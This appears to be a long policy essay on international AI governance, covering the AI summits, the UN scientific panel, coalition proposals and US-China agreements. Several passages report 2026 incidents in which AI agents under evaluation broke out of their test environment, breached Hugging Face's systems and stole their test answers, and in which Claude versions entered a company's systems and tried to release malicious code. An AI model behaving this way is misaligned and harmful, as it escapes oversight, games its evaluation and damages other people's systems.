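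Civil society can hardly have diluted the Paris and New Delhi texts if it had as little influence over them as its own members complain. Before the Paris summit, Amnesty International's *AI Action Summit must center enforceable regulation to AI driven harms* (2025) called for human rights protections that governments could enforce, not for weaker texts. According to Gupta, Modi announced the goals of the New Delhi summit in Paris a year earlier, so India had chosen its direction before the crowds arrived. A host that wants investment and national prestige has reason to draw a large crowd and to play down catastrophic risks. American policy also changed over the same period.

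Civil society may still have had an indirect effect. The 2023 letter criticized the focus on frontier risk, and AI Now thinks Bletchley provoked a useful argument about existing harms. This could have made it easier for later hosts to drop the frontier agenda. They replaced it with adoption and investment, neither of which the letter had called for.

Supporters of a frontier track point out that larger groups find it harder to agree, so the number of governments is a more likely cause than the number of charities. Switzerland could help to separate the two possible causes at the Geneva summit by letting unions and campaigners comment on published drafts while a small group of governments and companies negotiates on frontier models, though one summit would not settle the question.

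## The cases for the United Nations and for a coalition of AI powers

Some critics think the summits are the wrong place for this work, however well a host runs them. Supporters of the United Nations want a forum where every government has a seat. Others want the few states with powerful AI to settle the main rules among themselves, either as a group of allies led by the United States or through a deal between the United States and China. Governments tried parts of each idea in 2026, so there is now some evidence of how these ideas work.

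### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's two AI bodies have a founding text, which the summits lack. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members promised to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly established both by resolution in August 2025.

After an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed 40 experts for the Panel. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all serve in a personal capacity. The first co-chairs are Bengio, who also leads the summits' scientific report, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

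The Panel reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, along with shorter briefs on new issues. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can tell governments that a safeguard often fails but not that they must require a better one. Military AI is outside its mandate. UN officials run the secretariat but do not direct the scientific work or approve the findings.

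Governments argued over how independent the Panel should be. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, and the result is closer to their position. This somewhat weakens the case for the UN as the voice of excluded governments. Nominees from 30 countries commented on drafts of the summits' first full report, and a ministry in Accra may have less chance than those countries did to correct a draft of the Panel's report.

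Oweke also notes that the resolution did not say who would write the Panel's rules of procedure. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels leave such rules, including those on conflicts of interest, to an assembly of member states. The omission matters because four of the 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies. Nearly all governments wanted to protect the Panel from those companies, but Oweke doubts that they can.

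The Global Dialogue is for governments, though companies, academics and civil society also attend. The United Nations describes the Dialogue's purpose as discussing international cooperation and sharing lessons. The Dialogue has no power to make rules. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first meeting, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. The proposed themes included AI's social and economic effects, the lack of computing power and skills in poorer countries, and safe and trustworthy AI. The formal product is a summary by the chairs, so no government had to accept or reject a negotiated text.

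People from more than 170 countries came, including the Pakistani and South African speakers who, as described earlier, objected to safety standards that others had written. The Panel had released its preliminary report on 1 July, only five days before the meeting, so a ministry with two or three officials working on AI can't have done much with it beforehand. The Dialogue gave these governments a place to complain officially, but the same institutes and companies still write the tests. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in 2027.

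### The Panel's brief on AI agents

The Panel's first thematic brief covered safety in more depth. It assessed a breach that summer of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was evaluating. The Panel published an unedited version of the brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), sets out the main conclusions.

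The most immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The Panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do, and that today's safeguards may not work on agents able to plan around them. It concluded that stopping this incident does not show that people can reliably control such agents. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

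For governments, the Panel's main conclusion is that the problem is moving from AI models to AI agents. A failure in one organisation could spread to others and across borders. The Panel therefore says countries may have to treat AI safety as part of their shared security, not only as something for each company to manage. It does not recommend a treaty or regulator, which its mandate would hardly allow, but it reviews existing practices in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, including incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. One member, the engineer Qinghua Lu, said these practices would need adapting to cover "both the AI itself and the system around it". Dobbe and other safety engineers had asked for something similar from the summits' report.

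The brief weakens a common argument against the UN, that a universal body would neglect frontier AI in favour of development and access. The second edition of the summits' report had narrowed its scope partly because the UN Panel could take up broader concerns, but the Panel began with loss of control. Bengio's position in both projects may partly explain this. Critics who wanted the UN to start with other harms could reasonably complain that it has taken up the agenda set at Bletchley.

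### Legitimacy, and three objections

The best argument for the UN rests on the needs of countries that had no part in the early texts. A failure that crosses borders can hurt people in any of them, so they have a claim to be heard about how much risk others may run. They also need evidence they can trust. Oweke notes that industry funds much AI research, which tilts it towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. A health ministry in Jakarta may not want to rely on a company's tests of its own model, or on tests by an American or Chinese government institute. The Panel can't run tests for the ministry, but it can assess the published ones, and it will still exist if the next summit's host loses interest.

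Critics usually complain that the UN is slow, but most of its delay went into creating the Panel. The Panel's preliminary report came 21 months after the Global Digital Compact, whereas the interim version of the summits' report was ready less than seven months after Bletchley. A yearly report is quick compared with a climate assessment, which takes six or seven years, and the September brief appeared within months of the incident. Briefs are faster partly because they get less scientific scrutiny than full reports, as Oweke observes, so governments should treat them with more caution.

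Critics can also say that politicians picked the scientists, since the Secretary-General drew up the list and governments voted on it, with regional balance in mind. But the developing countries' proposal would have given governments more influence over nominations. On the climate panel, governments approve the summaries, and approval has become harder as the subject has become more political. The AI Panel's design confines most of the politics to the appointment of members. That seems a good trade, provided the members also agree on strict rules about outside interests.

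American opposition is a much harder problem. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, wrote in September that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI either. It had already refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. One version of this objection is reasonable, because most of the leading developers are American. The United States would therefore bear much of the burden of rules that 192 other governments had helped to write, and many of those governments would give up nothing.

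The General Assembly cannot oblige an American company to do anything. A stronger body, such as an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would need funding and American consent. Simon Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that when UN members discussed AI in 2024 there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. He thinks major changes in international institutions usually require a crisis.

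The American veto does less to block assessments of evidence. The United States voted against the Panel's members, and seven months later those members published an assessment of an incident involving one of America's most important companies. They still had to rely largely on what others had disclosed, because the Panel's job is to synthesise existing work.

### The proposal for an American-led coalition

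On 17 June 2026, President Donald Trump, President Emmanuel Macron of France and about a dozen technology executives met for a private lunch at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called there for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum for testing. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) relies on CNBC's account from two anonymous people with knowledge of the discussions, so the details are uncertain. Canada supported the idea of a coalition, but the lunch produced nothing binding.

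Unlike the UN, a coalition of AI powers could enforce a test for new models. If its members agreed on one, each could write it into its own law and punish companies that skipped it. The coalition would include the government with jurisdiction over most frontier developers, and it would be small enough to revise the test as models change. A common rule could also help companies that want to be more careful but fear losing ground to rivals, since it would slow their rivals too.

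The proposal has three weaknesses. It relies on the United States to lead an effort that its president doesn't appear to want. It leaves out China, whose companies would be free to ignore the rules and might gain from doing so. And it comes from executives whose products the coalition would regulate, at a lunch where most governments were not represented. Their advice may still be right, but a government outside the group would have good reason to ask who had checked it, particularly if the coalition's tests later became a condition of buying its members' models.

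### The calls to pace development

In the following months, people inside the industry asked for more than common standards. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the danger to humanity. Within days, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all said development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

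Amodei published a plan on 12 September. He wanted frontier companies to give outside evaluators the kind of continuous access employees have, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Under the plan, the companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from the United States and other democracies. Finally, these countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China.

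Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have rival states test models for cyber and biological risks before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves. He compared this to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with its deterrent. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make people much safer.

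The comparison is useful, but it also shows why the last agreement is so difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but to enforce a speed limit, each side would have to know how quickly the other's laboratories were improving their models, which the laboratories keep closely guarded. The employees' request for better tools is therefore a sensible place to start, since governments could pay for the tools before agreeing on a limit.

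Both governments rejected a slowdown. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail his country needed was a strong and smart president. The same day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) found that people in China also suspected an attempt to preserve America's lead. Amodei had made this easier to believe by repeating in the same plan that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China. His motives affect whether China would agree to a slowdown, though not whether one would make people safer, and an agreement without China would be much less useful.

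### What the United States and China agreed

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start talks between their governments on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. No official round followed for more than two years. Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published that September, Xiao (2026) found such a long gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents frontier systems had caused.

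During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, the two governments established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House added that both leaders would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the same dialogue and channel but calls the subject artificial intelligence throughout.

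Neither side said publicly what counts as an incident. American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The breach at Hugging Face, where one American company's agents entered another's systems, might not have qualified. Still, a channel can be worth having before anyone defines its use. If agents from an American laboratory got into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might easily mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack, and an early call could prevent that.

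The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump told NBC that both favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

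China's account is vaguer. It says Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that it describes no specific mechanism. Much of what the leaders reportedly agreed in Shenzhen is therefore known only from American officials. Trump also used the meeting of Pacific leaders there to oppose global regulation that could stifle AI, and three days earlier his government had tightened restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

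These results are modest, but they fit the American position better than any other international arrangement available. Kratsios accepted dialogue but objected to governance. A deal between two presidents creates no institution that could later outvote the United States. Either side can also leave it, which makes it fragile, as the two-year gap in the earlier talks showed.

### China's organisation

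China has also proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Premier Li Qiang called for it at an annual conference in Shanghai in July 2025 and suggested the city as its headquarters. At the conference a year later, Xi Jinping asked for shared governance rules and technical standards. China formed AI partnerships there with 28 countries, most of them in the Global Majority, according to Asia Times.

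The idea combines parts of both alternatives. Its language is universal, like the UN's, but one AI power proposed it and offered to host it. It probably appeals to governments that can't afford their own models because a partner may supply training, equipment and models as well as rules. The complaint about standards written elsewhere would apply to Shanghai as much as to Brussels or San Francisco. If the United States led a coalition of allies, countries might choose between two sets of tests according to whose technology they bought.

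### Whom each would bind, whom it would hear and how fast it could act

| | UN Panel and Global Dialogue | American-led coalition | US–China agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Nobody | Nobody so far; members could turn common rules into national law | Two governments, by political promise |
| Whom it hears | All 193 UN members, plus companies, experts and civil society | Invited allies and leading companies | Two governments |
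| How fast it has acted | 21 months to a first report, then a brief within months of an incident | No binding result from the June 2026 proposal | About four months from agreeing to talk to agreeing on an incident channel |

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and disrupts a hospital in Accra. Ghana could raise the matter at the next Global Dialogue, which might be most of a year away, and the Panel could explain what had gone wrong. Neither body could make the developer change its practices. A coalition might have required safer testing beforehand, if its members had passed such a law, but Ghana would have had no say in the level of safety required. Nobody would have to warn Ghana about the escape, though the United States might use its new channel to warn China.

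The coalition has the most potential to bind companies but has so far produced no results. The UN is clearly better at hearing those affected, although this has not yet given Ghana or Pakistan any influence over a test. Speed depends on the task. Two presidents can agree on a telephone line in an afternoon, but they are poorly placed to assess what an incident means. The Panel made such an assessment fairly quickly once it existed.

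The two camps could accept more of each other's ideas than their rhetoric implies. The United States and China could run an incident channel while the Panel studies incidents and publishes its findings. The camps would conflict over standards. If a coalition decided which tests a model must pass and expected everyone else to adopt them, the UN would be discussing decisions that the coalition had already made.

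### What would remain for the summits

If the UN became the main forum, the summits would lose much of their claim to speak for the world on AI. They would still have the advantage that companies make promises there. Sixteen did so in Seoul, and neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has obtained anything similar. A summit could ask each developer what it intends to do about the Panel's findings on AI agents. The case for a separate summit report would be weaker, particularly while Bengio leads that report and co-chairs the Panel.

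A successful coalition would move the frontier track that Velasco and colleagues wanted for the summits to a forum that excludes China. Coalition members might then use the summits to explain their tests to other countries, alongside sessions on investment and access. Critics of exported standards would find this worse than the current system, in which a Kenyan minister can at least object before governments adopt a text.

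A deal between the United States and China would leave the summits with more to do. Two governments that distrust each other may want a third party to host technical talks or compare their testing methods, and Singapore or Switzerland could do this at a summit. Other countries could also use the summit to ask to join the incident channel. Both powers signed the New Delhi declaration, so they still seem willing to attend a meeting that requires little of them. It is less clear that either would let the other participants see what they tell each other.

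## Whether the summits changed the international agenda

People who argue about who should run the summits, or what should replace them, mostly assume that the summits influence what governments worry about. One can partly check this assumption by comparing the problems identified in each summit's final text with what governments were already doing and what they did next.

### What governments signed

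| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 (both texts) | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation, bias, privacy | Chemical and biological weapons, systems that evade human oversight | Risks to information integrity | None, though "security aspects" need more study |
| Catastrophic harm | Yes | "Severe risks" | No | No |
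| Development and access | Help for developing countries to build capacity | Closing digital divides | First of six priorities | The main subject |
| Sovereignty | National approaches may differ | National frameworks should be compatible | Countries should own their "transition strategies" | "Respecting national sovereignty" |
| Main promises | Shared evidence and national policies on frontier risk | Cooperation between safety institutes, shared risk thresholds | A public-interest AI platform, studies of energy and jobs | Voluntary charters, platforms and guides |

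The word "risk" occurs 18 times in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi declaration. Such counts are crude, because governments can discuss a danger under another name. The New Delhi text on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade, has a section headed "Secure and Trusted AI", but the signatories name no particular danger there. They note that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remains important and recommend voluntary measures led by industry.

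At Bletchley, governments were much more specific about the risks. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, distinguished deliberate misuse from failures to keep a system under control, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, and no later summit text that both signed is nearly as specific.

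The Seoul summit produced a more detailed agreement among fewer governments. In the leaders' declaration, which the UK government also published, the signatories supported creating AI safety institutes and linking them. Its annex, the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), cites the statement on safety testing from the second day at Bletchley. The ten countries and the EU that agreed to the annex are the same governments listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Bletchley therefore set part of the agenda for Seoul, but only for these eleven participants.

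More countries joined the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. The ministers described severe risks from models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or that could escape human oversight. They also promised to agree on thresholds above which a model would be unacceptable without safeguards, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit*. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but its statement does not mention thresholds.

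International development was on the agenda from the beginning. The Bletchley Declaration mentioned food security, the digital divide and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, but only in a few sentences of a text mainly about frontier AI. The New Delhi declaration covered access to AI resources in its opening section.

### The turn at Paris

The shift had started in Seoul, where both texts had innovation and inclusivity in their titles as well as safety. France then divided its summit into five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. In their final statement, participants in the AI Action Summit (2025) praised Bletchley and Seoul for their "essential" role in cooperation on safety. The only risk they promised to keep working on was AI's effect on information integrity. They gave more prominence to their discussion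 of AI and energy, which they said no earlier summit had covered.

UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026) gives an unusually frank outside view of the French aims. It is a set of cabinet papers from 2025 that the Swiss ministries responsible for communications and foreign affairs wrote for their own government, which later released them on request. According to the papers, France wanted to promote the use of AI in the public interest and to present itself as an innovative technology centre. The ministries also write that the leading participants outbid one another with investment promises worth hundreds of billions.

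In the best-remembered speech of the summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that his government would do everything to defend America's lead in AI and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. But he spoke on 11 February, too late to have changed the subject of the summit's statement. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that EU governments discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and received the final version on 4 February. When the Council circulated the text again three days later, as the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), it reported only a minor change to the title.

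The change of government in the United States does not explain the shift either. EU governments saw the first of these drafts six days before Donald Trump took office, and France had chosen a broad agenda the previous year. French officials may still have softened the wording in January in the hope of an American signature, but the United States did not sign.

Britain and the United States refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. This fits British policy at the time, since the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days. It is also possible that Britain was simply following Washington, as critics suspected.

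The American government said less about its reasons, so they are partly guesswork. Vance's speech suggests a general dislike of international rules. The Paris signatories had also reaffirmed their commitment to the planned UN Panel and Global Dialogue, tied AI to the Sustainable Development Goals and called for avoiding market concentration. The Trump administration had little sympathy for any of this, and a year later it voted against appointing the Panel's members. A new draft would therefore have needed more on security to satisfy Britain and less on governance to satisfy the United States.

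### Why both powers signed in New Delhi

India got both signatures mainly by leaving things out. Unlike the Paris statement, the New Delhi declaration contains nothing on human rights, gender equality, market concentration, the UN's Panel and Dialogue or the earlier summits. It also contains none of Bletchley's language on frontier AI and catastrophic harm. The Trump administration could easily accept what remained, including voluntary measures led by industry, policies that "enable innovation" and respect for national sovereignty.

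China had its own reasons to sign the New Delhi declaration. It regularly insists on sovereignty, and the declaration's support for open-source AI suits a country whose companies publish many of the best open models. China had already signed a text on catastrophic harm at Bletchley and one on human rights in Paris, so India had no obvious need to omit either subject for China's sake. China did not sign the Seoul texts. The leaders' version committed governments to promoting "democratic values", a phrase that does not appear in the New Delhi declaration.

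The omissions therefore seem to have been made partly to get the United States to sign and partly because India preferred to talk about access. Only the drafts could confirm this. Perhaps American negotiators would have accepted a sentence on biological or cyber risks if India had cared enough to ask for one, since their government has worried about both.

Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the declaration, as did Iran and Israel, and Cuba and the United States. Governments that agree on little else could all accept it, probably because it required none of them to change anything. Nigeria and South Africa had signed in Paris but are missing from the embassy's list of endorsers, although the declaration's main subject was the access to AI that African governments often ask for.

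Frontier AI still received some attention in New Delhi, where companies made a separate set of voluntary promises called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. These appear in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026). The equivalent title at Seoul used "Safety" instead of "Impact".

### What Switzerland plans for Geneva

The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts former CERN director Fabiola Gianotti in charge of coordinating the preparations. She is also meant to attract senior participants and prompt initiatives that outlast the two-day summit. The government wants "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches", which leaves open whether there will be another declaration.

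Neither of the summit's two priorities mentions frontier risk. The phrase "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI" applies more obviously to a hospital choosing diagnostic software than to a laboratory training a model that could design a pathogen. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications says the framework should stay open enough to accommodate new developments, so Gianotti could include frontier risk without changing the theme.

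The cabinet papers help to explain why it has no place of its own. In June 2025 the two ministries gave five aims for a summit:

- to show off Swiss AI research and industry
- to present Switzerland as a bridge-builder between rival powers
- to protect Geneva's position as a centre of international organisations
- to promote AI as a public good in the service of international law
- to encourage Swiss companies and public bodies to use AI more

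The ministries were particularly worried about Geneva. They wrote that UN headquarters was trying to move digital policy to New York and that other countries, especially in the Gulf, were competing to host international bodies. When they described AI's dangers, they mentioned discrimination, opaque decisions and the misuse of sensitive data. These are real problems, and the five aims are ordinary for a host, but Switzerland could achieve them all without holding a session on frontier AI.

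Switzerland also hopes to spread its sector-by-sector approach to regulation. *Genf als Bühne*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), describes the summit as a chance to present this approach internationally. Hosting a summit can be a way to export a standard even if its final text never mentions that standard.

The budget is small compared with those of earlier summits. The ministries put Britain's spending at about 43 million francs and France's at about 11 million. Their own draft budget from December 2025 was 5.4 million, including a reserve, and the current estimate is around six million. The draft set aside 85,000 francs for working group meetings, 130,000 for winning the right to host and 575,000 for publicity. These figures make the substantive work look more neglected than it is, because the draft leaves out the salaries of the officials who will do most of it.

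To save money, the ministries proposed inviting ministers instead of heads of government, whose security would cost several million more. They accepted that this would probably bring the summit less attention. They also offered companies and other organisations sponsorship at four levels. A "gold" partner, paying at least 250,000 francs, would get a seat on a panel in the official programme. This may be compatible with the government's later rule that sponsors have no influence over the official agenda, but it lets a company buy a platform that a trade union would have to obtain some other way.

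Swiss officials do not agree on how much the summit should try to regulate. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the ambassador Thomas Schneider (2026) compares AI to engines, which countries govern through thousands of technical, legal and social norms rather than through a single institution. He led the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention, so he is not opposed to international law. But if he is right, a summit should look for gaps between existing rules. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, told the UN's Global Dialogue in July that the threats to recognise were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions, according to La Télé. He was speaking for a coalition of about forty countries, so this may not be a full list of Swiss concerns.

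Some politicians want much more. In *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, Gerhard Andrey (2026), a Green member of the Swiss parliament, calls for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy, large banks, and chemical and biological agents. He also wants independent testing, because manufacturers still largely check their own models. Members of every parliamentary group have backed a motion along these lines. He reports that the government hesitated at first but now recommends accepting it. Andrey supports the motion, so he has reason to be optimistic, but it may bring frontier risk back to the summits.

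### What was already under way before Bletchley

Governments had begun work on the most capable models before the first summit:

- **The EU's AI Act.** The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of large general-purpose models.
- **American company promises.** In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts.
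- **The UN Security Council.** It held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, with Britain in the chair.
- **The G7's Hiroshima process.** G7 leaders started it in May 2023 and issued their statement on 30 October, a date that Lele and Pradhan (2026) give in a feature for an Indian defence institute. With it came a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
- **The American executive order.** President Joe Biden signed it on the same day. It required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

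The G7 code of conduct and the American executive order on AI both came out two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Britain had announced the summit in June, so governments had nearly five months' notice, and the Americans may well have wanted something to show when they arrived. If so, the summit affected the timing of these texts more than their contents. The G7 had started its process before Britain announced the summit, and American officials were already building on the promises AI companies had made in July.

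These initiatives also make Bletchley's subject look less original. The US government, the EU and the G7 had all decided before the summit that general-purpose models needed special attention. The Seoul summit's best-known product, a set of commitments by many companies, also had a precedent in a similar policy that Anthropic published in September 2023, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities.

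Some results are much harder to explain without the summits. The G7 could not have obtained China's signature on a text about catastrophic harm, and the UN had not tried to negotiate one. The sixteen companies that made promises at Seoul included China's Zhipu AI and firms from South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, while the earlier White House promises came only from American companies. The *International AI Safety Report* and the institute network also came directly from summit agreements. No other forum was close to creating a similar report or network in 2023, though someone might have done so eventually.

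All of these required governments or companies from rival countries to act together. A summit is good at arranging that, even when others identified the problem first.

### Whether the summits lead or follow

If the summits shape the international agenda, subjects that a summit takes up should spread to other forums, and those it drops should get less attention. If the hosts mostly follow opinion formed elsewhere, the summits should change subject when that opinion changes, and leaving a subject out should make little difference.

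The hosts' choices fit the second pattern well. UVEK and EDA write that British prime minister Rishi Sunak wanted to draw attention to safety risks, which were "in the foreground" at the time. In the spring of 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives had warned publicly that AI might cause human extinction. By early 2025, governments were competing for data centres, and the Paris summit was largely about investment. India had spent years campaigning for wider access to digital technology before it hosted a summit on that subject.

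France is the most revealing case. In February 2025 it hosted a summit whose participants named a single risk. In September 2026 it used its presidency of the UN Security Council to call a meeting on AI as a threat to international peace and security, and the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, summoned the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Barrot explains why in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had got past the protections meant to keep them off the internet, and they stole the answers to their test. Several versions of Anthropic's Claude had also entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code. These incidents changed French priorities within about two months, and no summit took place in between.

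Frontier risk stayed on the international agenda even though the New Delhi declaration didn't mention it. Less than five months later, the UN opened its Global Dialogue with the question of whether AI could benefit humanity without causing "catastrophic harm", as Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) reported. The UN Panel then chose loss of control for its first brief, and the United States and China agreed to open an incident channel. The summits evidently can't remove a problem from other forums' agendas, at least when it keeps making news.

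On the other hand, Bletchley had left governments better prepared for the incidents. The UN Panel could draw on Bengio's experience of leading the summits' scientific report for almost three years. Several governments had institutes whose staff could read an account of a model escaping its test environment and judge how serious it was. Barrot complains that the incidents happened even though the companies had promised to secure their models better. He does not say which promises he means, but both companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and a minister can embarrass a company much more easily if it has already made a promise in public.

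Most plausibly, hosts follow the prevailing mood when they choose a theme, but the projects they start can outlast it. Concern about frontier AI already existed before Sunak took it up. He used a few months of unusual attention to commission a report and bring together governments that might otherwise have worked separately, and both projects continued after he lost office. The declarations have had much less lasting influence. Leaders built on a Bletchley text at Seoul, participants politely praised it in Paris, and they did not mention it in New Delhi.

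The way hosts are chosen may also give the summits some continuity in subject matter. According to the Swiss papers, the current host has a say in who comes next. Switzerland therefore needed India's approval, and it knew that other countries wanted the 2027 summit. It helped to chair India's working groups and planned a joint event at Davos. A prospective host has a reason to praise the current theme, as Schneider did in New Delhi when he welcomed India's focus on "People, Progress, Planet". This might make a sharp return to Bletchley's agenda less likely, whatever the wider mood.

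### Evidence that could settle the question

Drafting histories would be most useful for the Paris statement. The EU's records show that officials revised it after hearing from member states, but not who asked for which change. If the passage on safety was already short on 14 January 2025, France's own aims are enough to explain it. If it was shortened between then and 4 February, concern about the new American administration becomes a better explanation. Several governments must have the drafts, and a freedom of information request like the one that produced the Swiss papers might obtain them.

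National AI strategies are the best place to look for a summit's influence on other countries, especially the strategies of countries with no frontier company. Officials sometimes cite a summit out of politeness, so a citation alone proves little. Stronger evidence would be a strategy that uses Bletchley's definition of frontier AI, or a ministry that creates a post to deal with the risks on Bletchley's list. Researchers could compare countries that attended with similar countries that did not, before and after the summit. They would need documents from before the summit because Britain may have invited governments that were already interested in the subject.

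The existing evidence is too limited to show whether the summits changed the international agenda. Of the two African countries whose strategies Iluobe and Selvan rated "high" for attention to safety, Nigeria attended the Bletchley summit and Morocco did not. With only two countries, that result is consistent with either answer.

The Geneva summit will be a better test of whether summits change the agenda if it takes up a subject that few governments are already working on, rather than just adding a session on escaped AI agents, which had already alarmed them. In February 2026, before the Swiss government had settled on a focus, its president spoke of concentrating on AI and international law, which few finance or interior ministries work on. If Geneva took up that subject and officials in thirty countries were working on it a year later, using language from the summit, it would be hard to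 argue that the summit had only followed them.

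## Whether governments and companies kept their summit promises

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit are the best test of whether a summit changed what anyone did, and not only what governments discussed, because they listed the companies involved, set a deadline and required each company to publish a document.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

The sixteen companies that signed in May 2024 were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Four more joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials added their names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

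A database of AI policy documents reproduces the full text as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). By the Paris summit, each company was to publish a safety framework, a document about severe risks in which it would:

- assess the risks of its frontier models, including before deploying them
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it
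- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
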